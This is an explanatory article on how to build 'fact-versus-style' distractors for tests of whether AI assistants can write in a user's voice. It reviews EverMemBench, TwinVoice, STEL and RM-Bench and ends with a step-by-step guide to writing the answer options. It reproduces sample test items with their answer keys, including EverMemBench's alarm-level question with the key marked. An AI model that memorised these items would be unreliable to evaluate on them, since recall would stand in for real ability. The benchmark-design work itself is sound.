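# Fact-versus-style distractors in tests of how well AI assistants model a user

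## What these tests are meant to separate

Fact-versus-style tests are multiple-choice tests of how well an AI assistant can answer as a particular person would. The candidate answers differ in whether their facts are right and whether they sound like that person. Researchers give these tests to assistants that draw on a long record of past conversation, because writing on someone's behalf requires both remembering what happened and knowing how that person talks. The test's author writes each wrong option, or *distractor*, to attract a model that lacks a particular ability, so the model's wrong answers help show which ability it lacks.

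In a simple example, Sam asks in a work chat when the planning meeting is, and Dana has her assistant draft the reply. Last week the team moved the meeting to Thursday. Dana writes tersely, with no greeting or exclamation marks. The assistant can fail by getting the day wrong or by sending something Dana would never have written. The wrong day is usually the worse mistake, since Sam would miss the meeting. But if the job was to write as Dana, a chatty paragraph is also a failure.

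### Four replies to one message

A test author could turn this case into a question with the following four options.

| | Sounds like Dana | Does not sound like Dana |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Thursday now. Same room." (key) | "Hi Sam! Just a quick note that we've moved to Thursday, same room as always!" (F1) |
| **False** | "Friday now. Same room." (F2) | "Hi Sam! Just a quick note that we've moved to Friday, same room as always!" (FF) |

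The *key* is the correct option, here the reply that is both true and terse. The labels for the three distractors come from *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). F1 gives the true answer in a style that isn't Dana's (the label is unrelated to the F1 accuracy statistic). F2 states a made-up fact in Dana's style. FF gets both the fact and the style wrong. The four options form a *fact-versus-style matrix*, which covers every combination of true or false fact with matching or non-matching style. Test authors can also vary facts and style in other ways.

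*Style* means how a person writes, such as their formality, length, humour, jargon, emoji and directness. An assistant may learn it through *user modelling*, which is inferring stable traits of a person (manner of writing, skills, role, preferences) from past conversation and using them in an answer. *Persona imitation* is the narrower ability to produce text that sounds like a given person, whether or not it is true. For example, "Friday now. Same room." imitates Dana rather well but would send Sam to the wrong meeting. F1 is meant to catch models that get the facts right but ignore the person's style, and F2 is meant to catch those that match the style but get the facts wrong.

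Ordinary accuracy, the share of questions on which a model picks the key, cannot distinguish those two models. Blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average, which is the *chance level*. A model that knows every fact in the chat history but has no idea how Dana writes can rule out both Friday replies. It has to guess between the two Thursday ones, so it averages 50%. A model that knows exactly how Dana writes but none of the facts can rule out both chatty replies. It has to guess between Thursday and Friday, so it also averages 50%. In use, the first model would send correct messages, some of which read oddly. The second would get the day wrong half the time, and because its messages would sound like Dana, Sam would have no cue in the wording that anything was off.

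Real models are messier than these two, but the ambiguity remains, and it makes it harder to know what to fix. If a system gets the day wrong, its builders should look at how it finds and dates events in the history, but better search for events may not help a system that gets the voice wrong. Averaging over more kinds of question makes the problem worse. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) notes that a single accuracy number on EverMemBench, the test in which Hu and colleagues used the matrix, may mix direct retrieval, reasoning across messages, applying rules and fitting answers to a person.

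### Knowing what someone said and knowing how they write

A language model has no record of earlier chats unless something supplies it. In the *full context* test condition, the model reads the whole conversation history before each question. Products more often use a *memory system*, which is cheaper. This is software that stores past conversations and passes selected pieces to the model when a question comes. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a full history came to about 850,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the memory systems passed on roughly 1,000 to 3,000 tokens per question, less than half a percent of the whole. In a third condition, *zero context*, the model sees only the question and its answer options. A score far above chance in that condition suggests that the model can work out the answer from the options.

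Most tests of how well AI assistants model a user have covered the user's life and tastes. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which mainly tests recall of facts, dates and events from long chats between two simulated speakers. The questions in *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draw on 164 user attributes under five headings (lifestyle, belongings, life events, situations and demographics), and only 30 of the 500 concern preferences, by the count in *ContextFact* (2026). PersonaMem, from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), comes closer because it requires a model to choose the reply that suits a user whose preferences have changed. But its wrong options are outdated or irrelevant to the user, so a model can reject them without noticing how the user writes.

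Hu and colleagues go further and mark all of these, along with PersonaMem's second version, as lacking any test of "profile understanding", by which they mean implicit user modelling from long dialogue. That seems too harsh on the second version. In *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), users mostly reveal their preferences in passing, for instance through the content of an email they want polished, and the model has to infer them. All four answer options are reasonable, and one suits the user. This is user modelling, and the gap is narrower than Hu and colleagues suggest: the questions are about what the user likes, and they do not set the user's way of writing against the facts.

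A model that remembers Dana's preferences may not know her style, because the evidence for the two takes different forms. If Dana once wrote that she prefers morning meetings, that single message is enough, and a memory system can find it by searching for "meetings". Nobody in the chat states that Dana leaves out greetings, so the only evidence is the pattern across her messages. Hu and colleagues faced this problem when they designed a control condition for their other questions. To separate failures of search from failures of reasoning, they gave the model the messages from which it should derive the answer. They could not do the same for profile questions, because no short list of messages contains a trait that is spread over a year of chat.

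They conclude that style "cannot be recovered from isolated snippets", which is a little too strong, because one verbatim message from Dana already gives a fair hint that she is terse. How much of her style survives depends largely on what the memory system stores. Her exact words would preserve some of it, but a note that the meeting is now on Thursday would preserve only the fact, and the system could still get an excellent score on a recall test.

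Models are better at recalling facts about a user than at using them, even where style plays no part. Jiang and colleagues found that the leading models of early 2025 chose correctly on 60 to 70% of PersonaMem's questions about recalling facts and tracking changes in preference, but on only 30 to 50% when they had to work the user's current situation into a reply. If a model can know a user's stated preference and still choose a reply that doesn't fit it, then knowing facts about Dana is weak evidence that it can write like her.

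### EverMemBench

The main published use of the fact-versus-style matrix is EverMemBench, which appeared in February 2026. It is set in a fictional company with 170 employees in seven departments and five projects, in technology, operations, marketing, financial services and governance. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, generated the company, the conversations and the questions, with human checks along the way. Each project has three group chats, which run through the working days of a simulated 2025. The chats contain 51,023 messages averaging about 41 words, or roughly 300 messages per employee, which is a decent sample of each person's writing.

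Every employee has a written profile with a job, a set of skills and a setting on each of eight dimensions of style: formality, verbosity, humour, jargon, emoji, directness, warmth and manner of asking questions. The generator received these profiles when it wrote each day's chat, and a later check compared the messages with them. The test therefore has a description of each person's style that is independent of the messages, which it would not have for real people. But this also means that a message "sounds like this person" if it matches a profile that one model was instructed to act out. Once a team was in place, the generator could also shift a member's style by up to two levels on a dimension to suit the people around them. Real people do this too, but it makes style a less stable trait.

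Some settings vary little between employees. Hu and colleagues report that 78% of the employees are semi-formal and the rest casual, that 82% are friendly, and that barely 1% are indirect, so formality and warmth will seldom distinguish two employees. They argue that the combination of eight settings still gives each employee a recognisable fingerprint, and the published percentages partly support this. Based on those percentages, two employees picked at random share an average of 3.8 of the eight settings. A typical pair therefore differs on about four, which is enough to tell them apart in principle, though perhaps not from a message or two.

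EverMemBench has 2,400 questions. Of these, 762 ask for specific facts from the chats and 1,097 ask the model to apply remembered rules and decisions to a new situation. The remaining 541 concern a person's profile, and they divide into three groups:

- 176 *style* questions, in which the model drafts a message on someone's behalf and the right option has that person's tone as well as the right facts;
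- 169 *skill* questions, in which the model recommends a technical solution that fits what the person knows how to do and what the team has agreed to use;
- 196 *role* questions, in which the model proposes improvements from the standpoint of the person's job, so that a developer talks about code and not about test paperwork.

The matrix covers all three groups, so its "style" side is broader than the word suggests. In a skill or role question, an off-style option may be suitably worded but come from the wrong professional viewpoint. Only the 176 style questions, 7.3% of the test, are specifically about manner of writing. A model that went from getting them all wrong to getting them all right would raise its overall accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. An overall EverMemBench score therefore gives almost no information about whether a system can imitate a person's writing style.

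Although these questions request a draft, the model answers by picking a letter. Hu and colleagues chose this format because the right answer to a profile question depends on nuance, and they expected an AI grader of free text to add noise. The test therefore measures whether a model can recognize a suitable reply, which may be easier than writing one. PersonaMem-v2 offers some reassurance. Jiang and colleagues asked its questions as both multiple choice and free text and found that the results correlated strongly, but those questions were about preferences, and results for style could differ.

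Other researchers have also used the test. *RippleMem* (2026), which presents a memory system, reports results on the same 2,400 questions and includes the full-context condition for comparison.

The makers of EverMemBench also build memory systems. EverMind describes its work as making "long-term and evolving memory for agents". *China's EverMind Launches Open-Source Long-Term Memory System for AI Agents* (Qian, 2025) reports that EverMind is an incubation project of Shanda, the investment group of the Chinese billionaire Chen Tianqiao, and that it released an open-source memory system called EverMemOS in November 2025. Ten of the benchmark's eleven authors give EverMind as their affiliation, and the other works at Duke University. Six of the eleven also co-wrote the paper on the memory system, *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which argues that existing memory systems store isolated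 records and retrieve fragments. A benchmark on which such systems do badly would help that argument. However, the benchmark's published comparison covers four memory systems and EverMemOS is not one of them, so the team did not use it to rank their own product above its rivals. They have also released the benchmark and its code for others to inspect.

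## Choosing how facts and style vary across the options

Before writing the options, a test author has to decide how the wrong ones will be wrong. Published tests follow four patterns: replies by other people, a direct conflict between style and content, a grid of styles against correctness, and the fact-versus-style matrix. The choice affects how much the author can learn from a wrong answer and how much work each question takes.

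### Replies by other people

The easiest wrong options to produce are text that other people wrote. The test writer takes a message that a real person answered, uses that answer as the correct option and adds three replies by others. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,687 questions that roughly follow this pattern. The model reads some of a person's earlier replies (15 to 30 on average), sees a new message and picks the reply that the person gave. The questions cover three settings, each with its own source of wrong options.

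| Setting | Questions | Source of the wrong options | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social (Chinese microblog) | 2,000 | Real replies by other users to similar posts | 53.9% | 46.9% |
| Interpersonal (Telegram messages) | 2,500 | Real replies by other users, or text by GPT-5 (accounts differ) | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Narrative (eight novels) | 1,187 | Lines that an AI model wrote for three other characters | 90.2% | 89.4% |
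| Average of the three | | | 76.2% | 71.2% |

Du and colleagues describe the Telegram options as real replies when they explain their method, and their prompt tells the model that other users wrote them. But in their description of how they built the data, they report that GPT-5 generated them. If it did, a model could do well by spotting the one human message among three machine-written ones, without learning anything about the person. Both models did far better in the two settings where an AI model wrote, or may have written, the wrong options, which is consistent with models using this shortcut but doesn't prove it. In the novels, a model may also remember the line, since the books come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that is probably in its training data.

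Even when people wrote every option, their replies differ from the key in several ways at once. Suppose Sam had asked the whole team about the planning meeting, and the test used the team's answers:

- "Thursday now. Same room." (Dana, the key)
- "Wednesday at ten, unless they've moved it AGAIN"
- "no idea sorry, ask Dana lol"
- "Do we really need this meeting?"

If a model picks the Wednesday reply, its answer doesn't show whether it got the day wrong, misread Dana as resenting the meeting, or expected her to write in capitals. Right answers are just as hard to interpret. In one published case, a microblog user who once wrote fondly of a woman building LEGO answers a new LEGO post with an affectionate nickname that the post doesn't contain. Du and colleagues present this as a case of memory, because the reader has to know whose nickname it is. But a model could also pick the reply because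 the user has admired LEGO builders before, or because the gushing tone is familiar.

They try to identify the causes by sorting the questions. GPT-5 marked each question for six capabilities, such as recalling shared history, repeating a known opinion or reproducing a habitual tone. These marks describe the capabilities needed for the true reply, so they stay the same whichever wrong option a model picks. The published capability scores also average multiple-choice accuracy with two measures of free writing, so they are hard to interpret as results about distractors.

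On those scores, models did best on *lexical fidelity* (a person's signature words) and *opinion consistency*, and worst on *persona tone* (habits such as sarcasm) and *memory recall*. These results only partly support Du and colleagues' conclusion that models imitate surface style well but fail to keep memories and opinions stable. Models did poorly on memory, but opinion consistency was among their strongest capabilities, and the claim about surface style holds for vocabulary at most.

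Three annotators also tried 50 of the microblog questions. They averaged 64%, and their majority vote got 66%. GPT-5-Chat got 60%, only three questions fewer than the majority vote, though the abstract describes the models as "considerably below the human baseline". GPT-5-Chat got only 46.9% on all 2,000 microblog questions, so the 50 were probably easier than the rest, or the model was lucky. More tellingly, the annotators missed about one reply in three even after reading the history. A real reply is only one of many that a person might have written, and a stranger's reply to the same post may suit that person just as well.

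The pattern reduces the work of writing options and describing users' styles. In the microblog setting, nobody had to do either, because the true reply came with the data. Software removed users with short or repetitive replies, dropped questions with near-identical options and cut 8,045 candidates to 2,000. The final step ranked questions by how much better the user's history matched the true reply than the closest wrong one. This removes unanswerable questions, but it also favours those that a simple similarity measure can already answer, perhaps by matching topics.

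### Style in direct conflict with content

Topic makes style hard to measure, because people tend to write formally about work and casually about their weekends. A program that seems to recognise formal writing may only be recognising that the text is about work. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, avoided this problem by using paraphrases. Each question in their test, STEL, has two versions of one sentence, for instance a formal and an informal one, and two versions of an unrelated sentence. The program has to match them by style. Both versions of a sentence mean the same thing, so the program can't use topic to tell them apart. STEL has 1,830 questions, of which 815 concern formality, 815 simplicity, 100 contractions and 100 the use of digits for letters, as in "4ever".

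Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, turned these questions into conflicts and called the result STEL-or-Content. They take one sentence as the anchor and offer two options. One has the anchor's style but a different subject, and the other has the anchor's meaning in a different style. With sentences from STEL, a question looks like this:

- Anchor: "r u a fan of them or something?"
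- Same style, different content: "Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut."
- Same content, different style: "Are you one of their fans?"

The haircut sentence is correct. The programs in this test convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pick the option whose numbers are closest to the anchor's. Suppose a program adds *s* points of similarity for matching style and *c* points for matching content. The haircut sentence then gets *s* and the other gets *c*, so the program is right only if *s* is larger than *c*. In the original STEL, content adds the same amount to either way of matching the sentences, so any *s* above zero is enough.

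A wrong answer therefore shows that content outweighed style, but the model may still be able to detect style. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, could detect style when content didn't compete with it, scoring 80% on STEL. It scored only 5% on STEL-or-Content, where the two did compete.

After training on Reddit posts to separate style from topic, the best version reached 42%, still below the 50% expected by chance. Most of that came from formality, where it scored 69%. It scored 24% on simplicity and only 3 or 4% on digits and contractions. The low scores on contractions aren't surprising, because the wrong option may differ from the anchor only by using "it has" instead of "it's", and almost any measure will score two such sentences as similar. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, later trained embeddings on paraphrases that GPT-4 had written to vary 40 features of style.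 Their two versions averaged 29% and 31% over five kinds of question, against 22% for the earlier model. (These averages count each kind equally, so they aren't comparable with the 42%.) On formality they reached 72% and 73%, only slightly better than before.

Wegmann and colleagues warn that a high score can also mislead, because in every question the wrong option is the one that shares the anchor's content. A program could get everything right by penalising shared content, without any notion of style. It would reject "Are you one of their fans?" for being about fans. So they checked their best model in two other ways. On ordinary STEL, where penalising shared content doesn't help, it got 71%. When it had to recognise an author's writing, it did about equally well whether the competing text came from the same conversation (68%), the same forum (69%) or anywhere on Reddit (70%). They expected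 larger differences from a model that merely avoided shared content. The lesson is to report a conflict score only alongside a score from questions where the content is equal.

The three-sentence format has another weakness, which Wegmann and Nguyen call the triple problem. The test writer knows which version of each sentence is more formal, but not how formal either is. Suppose that, on a formality scale from 0 to 10, the anchor is at 2, its "formal" paraphrase is at 4, and the unrelated pair is at 7 and 9. The test counts the sentence at 7 as the match because it is the less formal of its pair, although the paraphrase at 4 is much closer to the anchor. Wegmann and colleagues expect this to be rare. Still, when annotators tried a sample of 602 questions on formality and simplicity, they got 78% right with all four sentences and 62% with three.

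The main expense is writing the paraphrases and discarding unclear ones. For formality and simplicity, Wegmann and Nguyen reused paraphrases that crowdworkers had written for earlier projects, but they still paid for further annotation and kept 1,630 of 2,113 candidate questions. Language models have since made this work cheaper. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs for each of the 40 features in Patel and colleagues' data, and annotators agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time.

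Whether these sentences are true doesn't matter to the test. "Content" here means what a sentence is about, so preferring content doesn't imply preferring true sentences.

### A grid of styles against correctness

Tests of *reward models*, which are programs that score a language model's answers, also vary whether the answers are true. Developers train the language model on these scores, so a reward model that favours long or nicely formatted answers will train it to write them even when they are wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment on quantum superposition. One reward model gave the correct explanation 4.48 points. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its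 score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

Liu and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). In chat, a concise right answer averages 40 tokens and a formatted one 423. The test pairs every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the right answer higher.

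| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

*Easy accuracy* is the average over the three comparisons where the right answer has the more elaborate style. *Normal accuracy* is the average over those where the styles are equal, and *hard accuracy* is the average over those where the wrong answer is more elaborate. If a reward model adds *t* points for being right and *e* points for being more elaborate, the right answer leads by *t* + *e* in an easy comparison, by *t* in a normal one and by *t* − *e* in a hard one. Normal accuracy therefore reflects how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy reflects how much style affects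 its scores.

In 2024, the reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, below the 50% expected by chance. On hard comparisons in maths, it got 28.4%. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has since reported 70.1% for one of its successors, and by March 2026 another model from that series led RewardBench 2, a related test, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

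More recent work tries to remove the bias from a given reward model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change a model's errors on RM-Bench, then reweighted the examples and retrained the model. They tried one set of example weights aimed at the three difficulty levels overall and another that treated the levels separately for each subject area.

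| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
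| Gemma 2 9B, overall weights (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, weights by subject (2026) | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29.4 |

Hard accuracy can rise for different reasons. Between the 2024 Skywork model and the larger 2025 one, normal accuracy rose by 11 points and easy accuracy by 3, so the newer model is better at recognising correct answers and less swayed by style. With the overall weights, Gemma's hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points while its easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and normal accuracy hardly moved. That model gives less weight to style but is no better at recognising correct answers. Wang and colleagues aimed for this result, with worse performance on easy comparisons and better performance on hard ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods also consistently lowered easy scores while raising hard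 ones. The weights by subject did somewhat better on RM-Bench, raising the overall score by 1.7 points, but they lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

SOLAR, unusually, did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests that it penalises elaborate answers. Its hard accuracy was far above that of the 2024 leader, but its normal accuracy was 7 points lower. A program can pass STEL-or-Content in the same way, by rejecting whatever feature the wrong option always has. The grid reveals this bias because the correct answer in its easy comparisons is the elaborate one.

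This design requires six texts per question, and someone has to check that the wrong answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the answers, then remove the formatting and summarise them to get the plainer versions. They checked code and maths answers against unit tests and known solutions. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors and human annotators checked them, and only 183 of 519 prompts were kept. The rewriting is also risky, because a summary may leave out the sentence that contained the error.

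RM-Bench doesn't involve any particular person. Its styles run from plain to elaborate, and most reward models lean towards elaborate. In a persona test, an author would replace "more elaborate" with "more like Dana". With two styles, the grid shrinks to four comparisons, and its rows and columns are the four options of the fact-versus-style matrix:

| | Friday, like Dana (F2) | Friday, unlike Dana (FF) |
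|---|---|---|
| **Thursday, like Dana (key)** | normal | easy |
| **Thursday, unlike Dana (F1)** | hard | normal |

### The two-by-two matrix

EverMemBench has the same four texts, but the model sees them together and picks one. A wrong pick then shows which ability failed (FF suggests that both failed or that the model guessed), but only if each fact and each style appears exactly twice among the four options.

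Suppose the question's author changes the meeting day in FF from Friday to Monday. The options now contain Thursday twice, Friday once and Monday once. Someone who knows nothing about Dana could guess that Thursday is right, because a question-writer who builds wrong options around a true answer tends to repeat the true parts. Style can reveal the answer in the same way if F1 is chatty and FF is stiffly formal, because terseness is then the only style that appears twice.

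One way to measure how much the options give away the answer is to count, for each option, how many of its two features (fact and style) it shares with another option. A guesser who knows nothing about the user picks the option with the highest count, breaking ties at random.

| Options | Key | F1 | F2 | FF | Guesser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact and each style twice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
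| F2 has Friday, FF has Monday | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| F1 is chatty, FF is stiffly formal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Both flaws together | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With both flaws, the key has the most in common with the other options, so a model can find it without any memory of the user. Even one flaw can hide what a model doesn't know. A model that knows Dana's style and none of the facts should pick F2 half the time. But if FF has Monday, the model can rule out the two chatty replies, notice that Thursday appears twice and get every question right, so F2 no longer reveals that it lacks the facts. If the flaw is in style, a model that knows only the facts can avoid F1 in the same way.

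Balance removes the cue completely. If the author swapped "Thursday" and "Friday" throughout a balanced question, the same four options would come out in a different order. The pattern of overlaps therefore can't mark either day as the true one, and the same goes for the two styles. I­t remains an open question how much current models exploit such overlaps, but an author can rule the problem out for free. F2 and FF must carry the same false fact, and F1 and FF the same wrong style. (An option can still give itself away by its length or by being implausible, which balance does nothing about.)

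The example style question from Hu and colleagues meets this condition. An engineer called Ruiqing Jiang wants a reply to a colleague about the alarm levels in a data format. In two options, the format defines two levels and reserves a third, which is true, and in the other two it has had three levels from the start. Within each pair, one option opens with "Good question!" and contains an emoji, and the other opens with "Hello" and has no emoji.

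Their construction rules balance the facts across the options but don't ensure the same for style. FF reuses the sentence structure of F2 with the stylistic expressions changed, so the two should normally carry the same false fact. No rule requires F1 and FF to share a style. That may do little harm in style questions, where the natural opposite of casual is formal. It is riskier in role questions because there are many wrong professional viewpoints. If the person is a developer, F1 might give a tester's view and FF a manager's, and the developer's view would again be the only one to appear twice.

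The matrix needs fewer texts than the RM-Bench grid, but its author must know more. The author must be sure of the true fact, find a false one that the chat history doesn't support, and know the person's style well enough to both imitate it and deliberately depart from it. Real replies can't fill the cells, since Dana's colleagues wouldn't have written the same wrong day both in her style and in another. EverMemBench avoids this problem because its employees and their profiles are invented. For a real person, someone would have to establish the style first, and ideally people who know the person would check the imitations.

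The matrix doesn't measure whether a model puts truth or style first, because the key has both the correct fact and Dana's style. Suppose a model gives an option *t* points for truth and *s* points for Dana's style. The key then gets *t* + *s*, F1 gets *t*, F2 gets *s* and FF gets nothing. The key wins whenever both numbers are above zero, even if *s* is a hundred times larger than *t*. Dana's style is no reason to pick F2's Friday over the key's Thursday as the meeting day, since both options are in that style. Frequent F2 answers therefore suggest that the model didn't identify the correct fact, or gave it so little weight that chance or some other cue decided, rather than that it prefers a convincing persona to the truth. Likewise, frequent F1 answers show that the model failed to recognise the style or didn't take it into account, not that it values truth above style.

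### Which pattern suits which question

Other people's replies are the natural distractors for testing whether a model can predict what a particular real person would write, because the test then doesn't depend on a test writer's idea of that person's style. All four options should be human-written, and human readers should try the same questions, since a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing that careful readers get 66%. Developers won't be able to tell from the score what to fix.

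Direct conflict suits tests of tools that compare texts, such as a program that checks whether a draft sounds like its supposed author. Such a tool may approve any draft on the right subject, and STEL-or-Content tests for this failure. The test's author should run ordinary STEL questions as well, to catch tools that have only learned to avoid shared content.

The grid is best for anything that scores each answer separately, including reward models and AI graders. Once the six texts have been scored, the nine comparisons need no further runs. An AI grader that judges persona imitation should probably be tested on this kind of grid before anyone trusts it, because it is most likely to go wrong on a false reply in a perfect voice.

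The balanced matrix is better for testing an assistant that has to choose one reply, because builders can see from the assistant's wrong answers which ability to work on.

To test whether a model favours persona over truth, an author needs two options that put them in conflict, and a finished matrix already contains both. The author first checks that the model can identify the right day, by offering only the key and F2, which share a style, and that it can recognise Dana's voice, by offering only the key and F1, which share a fact. If the model passes both checks, the author can have it choose between F1 and F2, with an instruction that favours neither. A model that picks F2 (Friday in Dana's voice) over F1 (Thursday in somebody else's) has favoured persona over truth.

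## Writing the four answer options

The writer starts with the key, changes its style to get F1, changes its fact to get F2, and then changes the style of F2 to get FF. Editing this way keeps the four options alike in everything except fact and style. But any mistake in the key carries over to the other three, so the writer should settle the fact and the person's style before writing the key.

One example is the alarm-level question that Hu and colleagues published. Ruiqing Jiang, who needs the reply, works on a system that monitors energy consumption. She designed the data transfer object (DTO), the format in which the system passes on an alarm. Her colleague Xuexin Yin is building the notification service.

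| Option | Opening | Alarm levels | Advice to Xuexin | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (key) | "Good question!" | Only "warning" and "critical"; Ruiqing will list "info" as reserved in the documentation | Use the two levels for now, with a default case as a fallback | Wink |
| C (F1) | "Hello, regarding the design of…" | Only "warning" and "critical"; "info" reserved with future growth in mind | Use the two levels first and set up default handling | None |
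| D (F2) | "Good question!" | Three from the beginning, because Ruiqing wanted the format to be extensible | Left out in print | Flexed biceps |
| A (FF) | "Hello, regarding the design of…" | Three already: "warning", "critical" and "info" | Support them fully | None |

Hu and colleagues shortened A and D in print, so readers can compare only B and C word for word.

### Step 1: Fix one checkable fact

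The fact here is that the format defines two alarm levels and reserves a third. Ruiqing wrote this in the group chat on 9 September 2025, the day after she finished the format and emailed it to Xuexin. Anyone with access to the chat can check it by reading that one message. "The format is easy to work with" would be a poor choice, because people who had read the same chat could disagree about it.

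The fact also needs a believable alternative, since F2 and FF have to state one. Numbers, dates, names and the status of a task usually have several.

Teams change their minds, so a question writer working from a year-long record has to check for later messages on the same subject. If Ruiqing had added "info" in October, the three-level replies would have become partly true. The published question has no date, so its answer key is right only if nobody changed the levels later. Adding a date to the question removes this problem.

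A reply usually makes several statements, but only one of them should vary independently. Ruiqing's advice to work with two levels follows from the fact that there are two.

### Step 2: Describe the person's style from many messages

The table lists the settings for the eight style dimensions in Hu and colleagues' profiles. The last column shows the chance that two randomly picked employees have different settings, calculated from the published percentages.

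| Dimension | Settings and share of employees | Ruiqing | Chance that two employees differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Semi-formal 78.2%, casual 21.8% | Casual | 34% |
| Verbosity | Moderate 38.8%, concise 34.7%, detailed 26.5% | Concise | 66% |
| Humour | Minimal 50.0%, occasional 34.7%, frequent 15.3% | Frequent | 61% |
| Jargon | Technical 50.6%, balanced 30.6%, plain 18.2% | Not given | 62% |
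| Emoji | Rare 54.7%, occasional 28.2%, frequent 17.1% | Frequent | 59% |
| Directness | Balanced 57.6%, direct 41.2%, indirect 1.2% | Direct | 50% |
| Warmth | Friendly 81.8%, neutral 11.8%, warm 6.5% | Friendly | 31% |
| Manner of asking questions | Probing 47.6%, clarifying 44.7%, accepting 7.6% | Probing | 57% |

About 139 of the 170 employees are friendly, so friendliness hardly distinguishes Ruiqing. Only about 29 use emoji frequently, and about 26 joke frequently.

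Common traits also make guessing easier. If F1 differed from the key only in warmth in every question, a model could always pick the friendly one of the two true replies and be right for 82% of employees without reading any of their messages. If the replies differed only in formality, always picking the semi-formal one would be right for 78%. The author should therefore build the contrast on traits that set the person apart from most colleagues. For Ruiqing, these are her casual tone, humour and emoji. If the three traits were independent, only about one employee in 170 would have them all. But casual writers probably use more emoji, so the real share is likely to be higher.

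A person's job can also reveal their style. Hu and colleagues took jobs into account when they assigned the settings, and technical staff tend to be concise, technical and sparing with jokes. A model can guess this style just from being told that someone is an engineer. Ruiqing is a good subject because she is an exception to this pattern.

*From stage to page* (2023), a study of how fictional characters speak, defines *distinctiveness* as the degree to which a character's speech differs in style from that of other characters, and it compares characters within the same text. A test author can likewise compare Ruiqing with the other people on her project, since her emoji won't distinguish her if the rest of the team uses them just as often.

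An author has to read more than one message to establish a habit. Ruiqing's message of 9 September contains "Good question!" and a wink, but the author has to read further to learn that "Good question!" is one of her catchphrases, that she winks in other informal exchanges, and that she adds a rocket emoji to her daily updates.

Research on recognising authors gives a rough idea of how much text is enough. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment with 50 authors on Twitter. Two programs identified the right author 51% and 54% of the time after training on 50 tweets per author, and 71% and 76% after training on 1,000. Another study in the survey put the minimum for novels in English at about 5,000 words. EverMemBench has roughly 12,000 words per employee, more than twice that minimum. Someone writing answer options only has to describe a few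 habits, so they can probably manage with less text than a program that has to pick one writer out of 50.

The messages should come from the same setting as the reply. According to the survey, sentence length varies far less in tweets than in longer texts from the web, so cutting up long documents doesn't produce realistic short messages. Ruiqing's design documents would be a poor guide to how she chats. Even her messages in another group might differ in style, since EverMemBench's generator could adjust an employee's style to suit the team.

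### Step 3: Write the key

The key states the fact in the person's style, using a few of the traits that set them apart. Ruiqing's key has her catchphrase, a plain statement of the two levels, some direct advice and a wink, in 37 words (not counting Xuexin's name). Adding a joke and three more emoji would fit the traits in her profile but would start to read like a parody. Her key also stays close to the message she sent, which makes it authentic but may help a model that only matches words.

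An author who has a language model write the key should give it the list of traits from step 2 as well as sample messages. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models received a few texts by an everyday writer, such as a blogger or someone writing work emails, and a summary of what to write, but no description of the writer's style. They struggled to imitate the style.

Poor imitation does the most damage in the key. If the key doesn't sound like Ruiqing, F1 may be just as good an answer, and the test will penalise models that have learned her style well.

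### Step 4: Write F1 by changing only the style

F1 has to make the same statements as the key. The author can check this by listing the key's statements and ticking off each one in F1. The alarm key makes four statements: the format has two levels, "info" will be a reserved item, Xuexin can go ahead with the two levels, and Xuexin should add a default case.

Option C makes all four in the same order. It also omits that Ruiqing will put the reservation in the documentation and adds that she is thinking of future scalability. These differences don't affect the number of levels, but a careful author would still remove them, because a model might choose between B and C based on a detail unrelated to style.

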